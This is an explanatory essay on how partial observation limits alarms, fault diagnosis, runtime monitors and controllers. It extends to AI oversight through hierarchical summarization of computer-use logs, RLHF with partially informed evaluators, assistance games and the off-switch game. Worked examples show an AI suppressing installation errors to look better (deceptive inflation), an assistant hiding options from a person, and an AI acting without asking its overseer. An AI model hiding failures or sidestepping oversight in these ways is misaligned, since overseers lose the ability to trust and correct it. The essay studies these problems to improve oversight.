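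A summary adds to this sum if it is more common in unsafe states and subtracts from it if it is more common in safe states, so the sum is largest when B contains exactly the summaries that are more common in unsafe states. This largest value is the total variation distance between P₁ and P₀. *AID* (Aryan, 2026), a paper on modelling the computers that run AI systems, defines this distance as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. The limit also applies to an alarm that sounds at random for some summaries, because each of those summaries adds only a fraction of its full contribution to the sum.

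The distance is 0 if safe and dangerous states produce each summary equally often, and 1 if no summary can come from both. In the two-tank plant, the panel always shows 70, so the distance is 0, and an alarm that sounds on 90% of dangerous occasions must also sound on 90% of safe ones. If the operator waits ten minutes, the average falls to 68 with probability 0.8 in a dangerous state and 0.2 in a safe one. The distance is then 0.6, so an alarm's rate on dangerous occasions can exceed its rate on safe ones by at most 0.6. An alarm that sounds at 68 reaches this limit.

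More evidence can raise the limit, but analyzing the same summary better or shortening it cannot. With three independent signals as good as the fall to 68, an alarm that follows the majority has a detection rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10.

More evidence does not help if the whole sequence of summaries has the same distribution in safe and unsafe states. *Equilibrium decisions under partial observation* (Ghoroghi, Rezgui and Ghaemi, 2026) studies such a case, in which a city tracks its transport network through a few indicators and wants to know whether the network has improved. Suppose the missing indicators can distort the measured improvement by up to one point in either direction. Readings that average one point could then come from a network that has not improved or from one that has improved by two points. Collecting more readings makes the average more precise but cannot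 distinguish the two cases.

For a single measured quantity with normally distributed noise, Ghoroghi and colleagues prove that no valid test can guarantee to detect an improvement more often than its permitted rate of false alarms if the improvement is no more than twice the largest possible distortion. This holds however many observations the test uses.

The same distance also limits predictions. In an example from Aryan, two servers store equal amounts of different data from earlier requests. A dashboard that shows only how full each store is gives the same history for both, but only one server has the data needed for the next request. Any prediction made from the dashboard must be off by at least half the distance between the two outcomes for at least one server. Here the distance is 1, so the error is at least ½, and a forecast of "50% likely" achieves that minimum.

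### One faulty machine among a hundred

Suppose a company has 100 machines that share its work equally, and each normally fails on 0.1% of requests. If one machine breaks and starts failing on 50%, the average error rate rises to (99 × 0.1% + 50%) / 100 = 0.599%, which looks like a mild fault on every machine.

A bad software update that raised every machine's error rate to 0.599% would give the same average. A customer who sends 1% of the requests would also produce it if half of that customer's files started to fail. The company should replace the machine if the machine is at fault, withdraw the update if the update is, and fix the handling of the customer's files if those are the cause. The table assumes that each customer's requests are spread evenly over the machines.

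| Figure on the dashboard | Normal | One machine at 50% | Bad update everywhere | One customer at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1% | 0.599% | 0.599% | 0.599% |
| 95th percentile of machines | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.599% | 0.599% |
| Worst machine | 0.1% | 50% | 0.599% | 0.599% |
| Each machine | all 0.1% | one 50%, rest 0.1% | all 0.599% | all 0.599% |
| Each customer | all 0.1% | all 0.599% | all 0.599% | one 50%, rest 0.1% |

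The mean is six times its normal value, so overseers can tell that something is wrong but not how to fix it. When one machine breaks, they can't tell even that from the 95th percentile, which excludes the five worst machines and stays at 0.1%. The maximum shows that a machine is broken, but not which one or whether nine others are just as bad. Figures for each machine show both, but they look the same for the bad update and the failing customer. To tell those two apart, the company has to group the same errors by customer.

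The maximum is also sensitive to chance. If each machine handles only ten requests a minute, a single error raises its error rate to 10% for that minute. At least one of 100 healthy machines will reach that rate in 63% of minutes. An alarm that requires three errors in a machine's ten requests would sound about once in two months for a healthy fleet, but in about 95% of minutes it would still detect a machine that fails on half its requests.

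Chance also makes the mean slightly more informative than the table suggests. With 1,000 requests per machine each minute, the total number of errors averages 599 in both cases, but its standard deviation is about 19 with a broken machine and 24 with a bad update. The total variation distance between the two distributions of totals is about 0.13, so a rule that uses one minute's total can diagnose a broken machine at most 13 percentage points more often when a machine is broken than when an update is bad.

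### When a hidden fault must show itself

An engineer may accept a late alarm if it always sounds eventually. In 1995, Sampath and colleagues gave a formal test for this in systems that move through a series of separate events, only some of which are logged. A fault is diagnosable if there is a number n such that, once n events have followed the fault, every sequence of events that fits the log includes the fault.

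Suppose a pump can become blocked, but no sensor records when this happens. A healthy pump repeatedly starts, produces a flow and stops, while a blocked pump starts and stops without producing a flow.

| What the log records | Can the log reveal a blockage? |
|---|---|
| Starts, flows and stops | Yes, within three events |
| Starts and stops only | Never |
| Starts, flows, stops and an hourly "idle" entry | Only after the next start, which may be any number of entries away |

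Only the first log makes the fault diagnosable. In the third, the fault appears as soon as someone uses the pump, but the pump can stay idle indefinitely, so no fixed n is long enough. A weekly test run would make a fixed n possible without a new sensor. The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island was like the second log because it did not show that the valve had stuck open.

Sampath and colleagues' method builds a second machine, called a diagnoser, that reads the log and keeps a list of every state the system could be in, each marked "fault" or "no fault". The fault is not diagnosable if the system can run forever, both with and without the fault, while the diagnoser repeats the same lists containing both marks. An engineer can run this check on the design before the system has ever failed.

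The definition counts every possible log, however unlikely. Suppose the flow sensor randomly misses one flow in ten. A healthy pump could then produce a log without any flows, so the blockage is not diagnosable. But the chance of five misses in a row is only one in 100,000, and a sensible operator would investigate long before that. With noisy sensors, a monitor that reports probabilities is more useful than one that reports a fault only when it is certain.

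### Monitors that estimate risk

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous plane approaching a runway with vehicles on it. The plane's cameras give only noisy evidence of where the vehicles are. A monitor has to use this evidence to estimate the probability that a vehicle will come too close, and raise an alarm if that probability passes a threshold.

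The "ideal monitor" described by Skurka and colleagues averages the risk over every course of events that could have produced the observations, weighted by probability. This minimises the average squared error, but it does not distinguish between situations that produce the same observations. In the two-tank plant, the ideal monitor reports a 5% risk at every reading of 70, although the actual risk is either 0% or 100%. They acknowledge that even an ideal monitor can be wrong about a situation for this reason.

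The ideal monitor also requires exact probabilities, which engineers rarely have. Skurka and colleagues therefore give each probability a range and have the monitor report the highest risk possible within those ranges. If the true values lie within the ranges, this "cautious monitor" never reports less risk than the ideal one.

Suppose the operator knows only that the probability that the two tanks are at 40 and 100 is between 0.02 and 0.08. If the average falls to 68, the risk is between 0.08 and 0.26, and the cautious monitor reports 0.26. If the average stays at 70, it reports 0.02. The plant should shut down when the risk is above 0.1, so the report of 0.26 will cause some unnecessary shutdowns if the true probability of 40 and 100 is at the low end of its range.

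The researchers learn the ranges from simulated runs in which the hidden states are known, and collect more runs where the monitor's verdicts are still uncertain. The ranges narrow as data accumulate, and the monitor's computation time is polynomial in the length of the record. With the same amount of data, the monitor was safer and more accurate than monitors that learned directly from observations without a model. But the designer has to list the possible states and the moves between them in advance. If the list left out the state 40 and 100, a wide range for the other probabilities would not make the monitor cautious about that state.

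Designers can also change the system so that its behaviour reveals more about its state. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird (2026), in *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions*, consider an aircraft that has to stay near a point on the ground. If it circles the point, its steering command is the same everywhere on the circle, so an observer who sees only the commands cannot tell where on the circle it is. They trained the aircraft's program with an extra reward whenever an estimator given only the commands located the aircraft accurately. In simulation, this made the aircraft easier to track, and it performed its main task almost as well.

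### Harm that appears only in combined records

Combining the records hid the fault in the fleet of machines, but other kinds of harm appear only when an overseer combines many records. Anthropic faced this problem after October 2024, when it released a version of its Claude model that could operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the method Anthropic adopted. A model summarises individual interactions, then summarises those summaries to give an overview of how people are using the system.

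An unofficial rewrite of the post, also titled *Monitoring Computer Use via Hierarchical Summarization*, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. A single request can look the same whether the user is testing the site or taking part in click fraud, in which people or programs click on advertisements to run up the advertiser's charges.

Combining records can make fraud much easier to detect. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of an honest account's sessions include a click on an advertisement, compared with 5% of a fraudulent account's. The total variation distance between the two accounts is only 0.03 for a single session, so an alarm that judges sessions one at a time is almost useless. Over 1,000 sessions, the honest account averages 20 such clicks and the fraudulent one 50. An alarm set at 35 clicks catches about 99% of fraudulent accounts and wrongly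 flags roughly one honest account in 1,000.

This works only if the first round of summaries keeps the detail that matters in the second. If every first-round summary reads "the user asked Claude to click a button on a website", an overseer can learn from the overview how many clicks there were, but not that most of them were on advertisements. The model writes each of these summaries from a single session, in which that detail may look trivial. Like an AI agent that compacts its history, it has to select what to keep before anyone knows which question will come up. An overseer who keeps the original records can at least return to them when the overview looks odd. Sumers and colleagues present the method as promising but early research.

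### Training an AI on what evaluators can see

Overseers also shape an AI's behaviour by judging it during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of results and choose the better one. A program learns a reward from their choices and trains the AI to maximise it. If the people see only part of what the AI did, the program learns to reward what looks good to them.

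Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical model of this problem. Let s be everything that happened in one attempt at a task, G(s) its true value to the evaluator, and O(s) the part the evaluator sees. The evaluator has a belief B(s′ | O(s)), the probability that what they see came from s′. They judge the attempt by its expected value under that belief:

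G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′), summed over the possible attempts s′

The evaluator prefers the attempt with the higher G_obs, with some random error. Given unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF therefore learns G_obs instead of the true value G, apart from a constant that makes no difference. It gives two attempts that look the same the same score, no matter how much their true values differ.

An attempt's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it does not. Its underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two ways in which an AI's policy can be worse than the best one:

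- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy raises the average overestimation error and looks better to the evaluator than the best policy does.
- **Overjustification:** the policy lowers the average underestimation error, but its true value is lower than that of the best policy. The AI pays too much to prove that it has done well.

They prove that a policy selected by RLHF shows at least one of these faults if it is not truly optimal, the truly optimal policy would not also have looked best, and what the evaluator sees is determined entirely by what happened. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. The selected policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the optimal policy, so this difference is larger for the selected policy. That policy must therefore have a higher average overestimation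 error than the optimal policy, a lower average underestimation error, or both.

The definition of deceptive inflation does not require any intention to deceive. It describes what training selects for.

### Installing software under a partial log

In one example, an AI installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. The evaluator sees only a log. The AI can stop after installing the drivers, or it can try to install CUDA in one of two ways. If it does so normally, the log records success or failure. It can also use a setting that suppresses error messages.

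The AI gets 1 point for installing the drivers and another 10 for installing CUDA. It loses 5 points if the CUDA installation fails, or 6 if it also suppresses the errors, because the evaluator dislikes not being told. A log that mentions only the drivers can come from an AI that stopped after installing them, for a total of 1, or from one that tried to install CUDA, failed and suppressed the errors, for a total of −5.

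The table compares two cases. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and an evaluator who sees the short log assigns a probability of 0.5 to a suppressed failure. In the second, it installs successfully 10% of the time, and the evaluator assigns a probability of 0.9.

| After installing the drivers | True value, first case | Apparent value, first case | True value, second case | Apparent value, second case |
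|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the AI should attempt the installation and log any errors, but suppressing them looks better. The short log scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, while a visible failure scores −4. RLHF therefore trains the AI to suppress errors, which is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5.

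A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this. If the evaluator's probability of a suppressed failure were above 5/6, the short log would score below −4, and the AI would do best to log its errors. But in the second case, suspicion causes a different problem, overjustification. The AI should stop after installing the drivers, since CUDA will probably fail. To the evaluator, though, an AI that stopped looks like one that hid a failure, so RLHF selects the open attempt, which lowers the true value to the evaluator by 3.5.

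A trusting evaluator would not fix the second case, because the AI would then learn to attempt the installation with errors suppressed. Lang and colleagues show that when the CUDA installation's chance of success is above zero but below ⅓, ordinary RLHF does not reach the right policy, however trusting or suspicious the evaluator is.

The evaluator's mistake is to interpret the short log the same way regardless of what the AI has learned to do. An evaluator who knew the AI's exact policy could value it correctly even without a log, by calculating its average result. Real evaluators do not know the exact policy, and it is harder to learn when it changes during training.

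The researchers tested the example with a simulated evaluator, and the AI switched policies exactly where the theory predicted. This confirms the calculation but is not evidence about people. For evidence about people, they cite experiments such as one by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which people with limited time judged a language model's answers. Training the model with RLHF made the evaluators more likely to accept wrong answers. Having too little time differs from missing part of the log, although both leave the evaluator with an incomplete view.

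### What modelling the evaluator's beliefs can repair

Ordinary RLHF assumes that the evaluator sees everything. If a training program has information about what the evaluator sees and believes, it can instead look for a reward that explains the evaluator's choices given that limited view. Lang and colleagues tried this on the CUDA example and on another about installing NumPy, a Python package.

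In the NumPy example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so the log looks the same as if the AI had skipped it. The AI can also produce a long report that the evaluator would rather not read. Ordinary RLHF trains the AI to skip the installation if the evaluator is trusting, and to write the long report if the evaluator is sceptical. Installing NumPy quietly is the right policy, but it doesn't look best at any level of trust. The program that took the evaluator's beliefs into account selected the right policy in both cases.

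It did less well on CUDA. It still learned to suppress errors in the first case, and though it found the right policy in the second, the researchers attributed that to luck. A successful installation gives the same log whether or not the AI suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the evaluator thinks the two are equally likely, values of 10 and 10 fit the feedback, but so do 0 for a normal success and 20 for one with errors suppressed. A program that settles on the second pair will train the AI to suppress errors, and more feedback of the same kind cannot correct it.

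In general, a change to the reward is undetectable if it leaves the evaluator's expected value of every possible log unchanged, or shifts them all by the same amount. Lang and colleagues call the set of undetectable changes, apart from a constant, the ambiguity. Let **B** be the matrix of the evaluator's beliefs and **Γ** the matrix that adds up the rewards in each attempt. The ambiguity is then

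ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**

The first part contains all changes in the value of attempts that average to zero for every log. The second limits these to changes that could come from assigning a reward to each state. In the NumPy example, only the zero change satisfies both conditions, so the feedback determines the value of every attempt up to a constant. Where ambiguity remains, some rewards that fit the feedback can lead to even worse policies than ordinary RLHF does.

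Even without ambiguity, the program needs a model of the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values. But beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody assigns a probability to every possible course of events in a complicated task. The researchers suggest modelling people's expectations about the few features that matter to them.

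They also mention two ways to give the evaluator more information. One is to combine a few laborious evaluations based on a full view with many easier ones based on a partial view. The other is to let the evaluator ask the AI about what the evaluator cannot see, but that requires a reliable way to get truthful answers, which was an unsolved problem when they wrote. In the first case of the CUDA example, an inspector could supply the missing comparison by checking the actual commands in some of the successful runs.

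### When an assistant hides information to help

So far, better information has helped the overseer or made no difference, as Blackwell's theorem guarantees for a single decision-maker. With two parties, the effect of better information also depends on what each can work out from the other's actions.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies a person and an AI assistant who want exactly the same outcome. Only the person knows their own preferences, and each may see things the other does not. An assistant's action interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the person a more informative signal in Blackwell's sense.

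In one example, a person asks for a list of the CUDA versions they could install. The assistant knows which ones are compatible with the computer's other software, but the person doesn't. The assistant cannot send a message, but it can remove items from the list. Suppose four versions are available and one is compatible. With the full list, the person picks the compatible version 25% of the time. If the assistant removes the three incompatible versions, the person always picks the compatible one, even without knowing that the assistant has changed the list.

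Each removal, considered alone, leaves the person with less information. But if the person knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, they learn more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore distinguish between single actions that interfere and whole policies that interfere. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies, one for the assistant and one for the person, in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere, though it may have to include actions that do.

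If the person follows an optimal policy, the assistant never needs to interfere when it has no private information, or when it can tell the person everything it knows without any drawback. Emmons and colleagues doubt that such communication is realistic, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

In their model, an assistant can also benefit from revealing errors. An assistant installs CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation succeeds half the time. A person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment loses 0.5 on average, so the person skips it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only after a successful installation and gains 0.5 on average. The assistant shares the person's payoff, so it turns logging on. The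 AI in Lang and colleagues' example had the opposite incentive because its training rewarded it based on the evaluator's impression of the result.

An assistant may have other reasons to interfere if the person does not follow an optimal policy. In one example, a person chooses between two computers, both suited to ordinary processing. The assistant disguises one as a graphics computer to learn which kind the person prefers, so that it can choose correctly for them later. Here the assistant's policy as a whole interferes too. The assistant has no reason to do this if the person can state a preference.

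The last reason concerns people who make mistakes. Suppose a person has to choose between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual identifies the better setting and gives its exact value, while a short summary only identifies it. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose the worse option more often when the two are closer in value. With the summary, the person compares an expected value of 4 with 0, chooses correctly 98.2% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, the person averages 0.73 when the better setting is worth 1 and 6.99 when it is worth 7, or 3.86 overall.

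The difference is small and depends on the assumed pattern of mistakes. The calculation doesn't include the length of the manual, which would probably matter to a real reader. Emmons and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

One simulation tested the trade-off between helping and hiding. A person chose among five products, each worth the sum of two attributes. The person could see one attribute, and the assistant could see the other for some of the products and hide products from the person. When the assistant had no private information, every product it hid lowered the average payoff. The more it knew, the more products it was worth hiding, but hiding too many kept the person from seeing attributes that the assistant couldn't see either.

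### When an AI has reason not to ask

An overseer may also be able to stop an AI. In the original off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), an AI that shares a person's goals can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Waiting is always safe because the person is rational and knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2025) drops the assumption that the person is fully informed.

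In the File Deletion Game, the AI writes code to delete files on a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a value of 0.

| Version | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
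| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code gives −1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0. The average payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The two do best when the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

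Even though the AI and the person are both rational and want the same thing, the AI should sometimes act without asking. If it always asks, the person can't tell whether the code is legacy or modern and gives the same answer for both, although the right answer depends on which it is. Under the better policy, the AI asks only when the code is modern, so the person can infer from the question that it is.

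Telling the person more can make the AI ask less often. In a second version of the game, the possible systems are 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and the AI's code is type A or B.

| Version | Running type A | Running type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version, the AI should always ask. The person agrees on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If the person sees the full version number, the AI does best by running type A without asking and asking only about type B. The person then refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on the other two, for an average payoff of 4/3. If the AI always asked this better-informed person, the average payoff would be 7/6.

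Garber and colleagues prove that giving either party more information never lowers the payoff if both follow the best pair of policies. But the extra information can make the AI ask more or less often, and making the AI less informed can also make it ask less often. A designer therefore cannot rely on simple changes to what each party knows to make the AI defer more.

If the AI can tell the person everything it has observed, it can always ask without any loss. In the first game, the AI would only need to tell the person the type of code. The person would then allow only the two combinations with positive payoffs, for an average of 2. But if the channel is too narrow for the AI's full observation, the AI can end up asking less often than it would with no channel.

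The guarantee about extra information also fails if the person decides without considering why the AI asked. Garber and colleagues show that such a person can get a lower payoff when better informed, which gives the AI a reason to prefer that the person know less. This may apply to overseers who approve or refuse requests one at a time without knowing when the AI chooses to ask.

The results assume that asking doesn't reduce the payoff, that there is only one decision, and that the payoffs are correct. Garber and colleagues warn that a payoff function may not capture everything a person wants. Suppose the first game's table is wrong, and running legacy code on version 1.0 loses 3 instead of gaining 3. An AI that runs legacy code without asking then averages 0.25, while one that always asks still averages 1, because the person on version 1.0 refuses.

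## How much must a controller see to keep a system safe?

An operator who runs the two-tank plant whenever the reading is 70 has the lowest possible average cost but has an accident 5% of the time. If the owner cannot accept any accidents, the operator needs a rule that is safe in every state that could have produced the reading.

*Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) defines this requirement as a game. The controller observes part of the state and chooses an action, then the environment chooses any next state the system's dynamics allow. A run is safe only if every state in it meets a safety condition. The definition contains no probabilities, so a controller that can fail does not pass, however rare the failure.

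### The common safe action

A common safe action is one that is available and safe in every state of a cell. A controller that sees only a summary can guarantee safety for one step if and only if every cell it can reach has a common safe action.

To prove this, let S(s) be the set of actions that are available in state s and cannot lead to an unsafe result. A rule takes the same action in every state of a cell. If the rule is safe, that action belongs to S(s) for every state s in the cell, so it is a common safe action. Conversely, if every cell has a common safe action, a rule that picks such an action for each cell is safe in every state.

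Shutting down the plant is safe in all three states. Suppose the tanks can also be at 20 and 120, and that a pump keeps the hot tank from bursting but works only while the plant is running.

| Tank temperatures (°C) | Average shown | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|
| 70 and 70 | 70 | run, shut down |
| 65 and 75 | 70 | run, shut down |
| 40 and 100 | 70 | shut down |
| 20 and 120 | 70 | run |

No action appears in all four rows, so no rule based on the average is safe. Choosing at random doesn't help. If the operator runs the plant with probability q, the chance of an accident is q at 40 and 100 and 1 − q at 20 and 120, and either q or 1 − q is at least ½.

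The new state removes the guarantee however rare it is, but it would barely change the average cost. If it occurs once in 10,000 readings and shutting down in that state costs 1,000, the average cost of shutting down rises from 10 to 10.1. Running is still the better choice on average, at about 5.

An action can be safe now and still lead to a cell whose states share no safe action. The engineer therefore looks for a set C of acceptable states and counts an action as safe only if all its possible results are in C. If the states in each cell that belong to C share such an action, a controller that starts in C can stay there forever, because every move ends in C, where another such action is available.

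### How many situations need different responses?

W. Ross Ashby studied a similar question before he helped prove the good regulator theorem. One exercise in his *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) concerns a butler who knows that one of three guests is coming to dinner. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry.

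No drink suits all three guests, so a butler who has to pour before opening the door may pour the wrong one. But sherry suits both men, so he only needs to know whether the guest is Mrs. B.

Ashby's law of requisite variety covers a harder case, in which the same response never produces the same outcome for two different disturbances. With r disturbances and c responses, the regulator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below r/c. It needs a different response for each disturbance that leads to the same outcome, so one outcome can cover at most c disturbances. With nine disturbances and three responses, there are at least three outcomes. Holding the outcome constant would take nine responses, and the regulator would have to tell all nine disturbances apart.

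The plant doesn't fit this table, because shutting down has the same safe outcome in several states. Ashby allows for such cases by lowering the minimum to r/(kc) when an outcome can appear up to k times in a column.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls requisite variety a limited tautology and warns that treating it as an empirical truth may lead designers to miss options. Ashby wrote that the law does not depend on experiment, since it concerns only how entries can be arranged in a table. The web page *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a complex environment using two actions, moving more randomly or less randomly. It can use the same response in many situations.

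*AI Harness* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026) gives a minimum number of summaries that takes into account that different states can share a safe response. Each state is a point in a graph, and two points are joined if no action is safe in both states. The controller needs at least as many different summaries as the number of colours needed to give joined points different colours. In the butler example, Mrs. B is joined to each of the men, but the men are not joined to each other, so two colours are enough.

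The number of colours is only a minimum for the number of summaries the controller needs. Suppose the safe actions are 1 and 2 in one state, 2 and 3 in another, and 1 and 3 in a third. Every pair of states shares a safe action, so the graph has no edges and can be coloured with one colour. But no action is safe in all three states, so the controller needs more than one summary.

### Supervisors that allow and forbid events

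Lin and Wonham (1988), in *On observability of discrete-event systems*, studied how to control systems of separate events, like those in Sampath and colleagues' test for hidden faults. A supervisor sees some of the events and can forbid some of them, and a specification lists the sequences it should allow.

Suppose a machine loads a sheet of glass and then presses it. The sheet may crack during loading, but no sensor detects this. The specification allows "load, press" and forbids "load, crack, press". No supervisor can enforce this specification exactly, because it sees only "load" in both cases and so cannot allow pressing in one while forbidding it in the other.

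In Schmidt's lecture notes, *Advanced Topics in Supervisory Control for Discrete Event Systems*, a specification is observable if, when it allows an event after one of two sequences that look the same, it also allows that event after the other whenever the event is possible there. A supervisor that produces exactly the specified behaviour exists if and only if the specification is observable and never requires the supervisor to stop an event it cannot forbid.

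This is a stricter requirement than safety. A supervisor that forbids all pressing is safe, because no cracked sheet is pressed, but it also blocks the good sheets.

Checking whether a specification is observable takes fairly little computation. The work grows with the number of states in the machine times the square of the number in the specification. With 100 states in each, it takes on the order of a million steps. Finding a good substitute for a specification that fails is harder. Ramadge and Wonham note in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* that most control problems of this kind are NP-complete or worse, and that there may be no single best substitute. In the plant with four states, one safe design prevents the tanks from reaching 20 and 120 and always shuts down at 70. Another prevents them from reaching 40 and 100 and always runs. Each allows a state that the other forbids, and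 no safe design allows both.

Ramadge and Wonham also give an example with two vehicles on a one-way track of four sections. The vehicles must never be in the same section, and no detector registers a vehicle's move from the first section to the second. Their method produces a supervisor that keeps the second vehicle at the station until the first has reached the last section. If the supervisor could see every move, the second vehicle could enter the first section as soon as the other had left it.

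### Checking an AI agent's proposals

Some programs that run AI agents check each action the AI model proposes before it takes effect. In Zhong and Zhu's framework, the checking software receives the proposal and some facts about the system, then accepts, changes, delays or blocks the action. Disturbances that the software cannot foresee may follow. Here a cell is the set of all states that look the same to the software and in which the AI model could have made the same proposal.

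A model's proposals depend on the session's history as well as the present state. To simplify the analysis, a designer might ignore the history and assume that in each state the model can make any proposal that some history could lead it to make there. This assumption omits no possible proposal, but Zhong and Zhu prove that the simplified analysis never certifies more states as safe than the full one, and that it can certify fewer or none.

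Their smallest example has two states and two histories, as does this invented case. A database uses either an old format or a new one, and the agent has read the manual for one of them. It always writes in the format it has read about, and a write in the wrong format corrupts the database. The software can only let each write through.

If the agent has read the manual that matches the database, the session stays safe forever. The full analysis certifies both matching pairs, the old database with the old manual and the new database with the new manual. The simplified analysis certifies neither, because it assumes that either kind of write can arrive at either database. It fails only because it discards the information about which proposals go with which histories. Merging histories does no harm if each merged cell has an action that is safe for every history in it.

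The comparison assumes that the software can see the full state, including the relevant history. If it can't, the proposal may supply the missing information. Suppose the software has to choose between two backup methods before each write without knowing which of two formats the database uses, and each method destroys data in one of the formats. If every agent has the right manual, a proposed write in the old format reveals that the database is old, and the software can choose the right method.

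Zhong and Zhu prove that seeing the proposal never makes safety harder to guarantee. Seeing the proposal makes safety newly possible if it splits a cell with no common safe action into smaller cells that each have one. Similarly, the person in the off-switch game learned from the AI's decision to ask.

The guarantee depends on the assumptions about what agents propose. If an agent has the wrong manual, the software may choose the backup method that destroys data. When the chance that some assumption fails is at most 1 in 10,000 at each step, the chance of leaving the safe states within 1,000 steps is at most 10%.

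Software with a memory can list the states that are still possible, as Sampath and colleagues' diagnoser does, and look for an action that is safe in all of them. With N states, there are up to 2^N − 1 different lists, about a million for 20 states and a trillion for 40. A shorter record, such as a summary written by a language model, preserves the safety guarantee only if it keeps every distinction that matters for later proposals, observations and safe actions.

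### Removing information or authority

Zhong and Zhu tested the software on 30 tasks of two, four or six updates each. Models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-4 families proposed the updates. The software could send each one to server A or server B, or hold it. Only one server was correct at any moment, and sending an update to the other broke the rules. The software also had to make every update exactly once. A server sometimes acknowledged an update without making it, in which case a second attempt always worked.

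The researchers ran each task five times per model and replayed the same proposals under four set-ups, giving 450 runs per set-up. The model made an invalid proposal in 22 of the 450, and the table covers the other 428.

| Set-up | Rule violations | Tasks completed | Completions the software could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information and authority | 0 | 428 | 428 |
| No information on which server is correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
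| Can send updates only to server A | 0 | 410 | 410 |
| No check on whether an update took effect | 0 | 410 | 0 |

Without information on the servers, holding was the only action that was safe in every case, so the software never started a task. When it could use only server A, it stopped as soon as B became the correct server. Without the check on effects, repeating an update risked making it twice, and moving on risked leaving it out. The software always moved on, so it could not determine which tasks it had finished.

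The researchers programmed the controllers to follow the theory, so the zero completions confirm the reasoning but do not measure how a real product would behave. The run with only server A also shows how many completed tasks were lost to the guarantee. Software that could not identify the correct server and always guessed A would have completed the same 410 tasks and broken the rules in the other 18.

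Some of the published counts are inconsistent. With full information, 85 first attempts failed to take effect. If the set-ups shared the same sequence of failures, as Zhong and Zhu describe, software that never retried should have left at least 22 tasks unfinished, but they report 18. This discrepancy doesn't affect the argument about common safe actions. Zhong and Zhu also note that the experiment does not directly test their result on merged histories.

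### The data-rate theorem

So far, the number of situations has been fixed. In an unstable system, however, uncertainty grows by itself, so the controller needs a steady supply of information. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate at which this information must arrive.

Suppose that any error in a machine's position quadruples at each step unless the controller corrects it. At first, the controller can place the position only within a range of width 1. Before each step, a sensor sends the controller one bit that identifies which half of the range contains the position. The first bit cuts the width to ½, and the first step then quadruples it to 2. The width is 4 after the second step and 1,024 after the tenth. The controller can shift the range by moving the machine, but this does not narrow the range.

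With M possible messages per step, the width changes by a factor of 4/M. Random disturbances add a further width w at each step.

| Messages per step | Bits | Width after ten steps, no disturbances | Long-run width with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1,024 | grows without limit |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | grows by w at every step |
| 5 | 2.32 | 0.11 | 5w |
| 8 | 3 | 0.001 | 2w |

Two bits are therefore not quite enough when there are disturbances. In general, if errors grow by a factor a at each step, the controller needs more than log₂ a bits per step. Gupta and Murray state the theorem in *Lecture Summary* for systems with several unstable quantities, where the threshold is the sum of the logarithms of their growth factors.

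If disturbances have no fixed upper limit, a rare large one can push the position outside the range that the messages cover. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, prove that the smallest whole number of messages above the growth factor a is still enough. A growth factor of 4 requires five messages, and any factor below 2 requires only one bit. In their one-bit scheme, most bits indicate whether the position is to the left or right of the target. At scheduled times, a bit instead indicates whether the position is still within the expected range. If the position is outside it, the controller stops correcting and searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the position.

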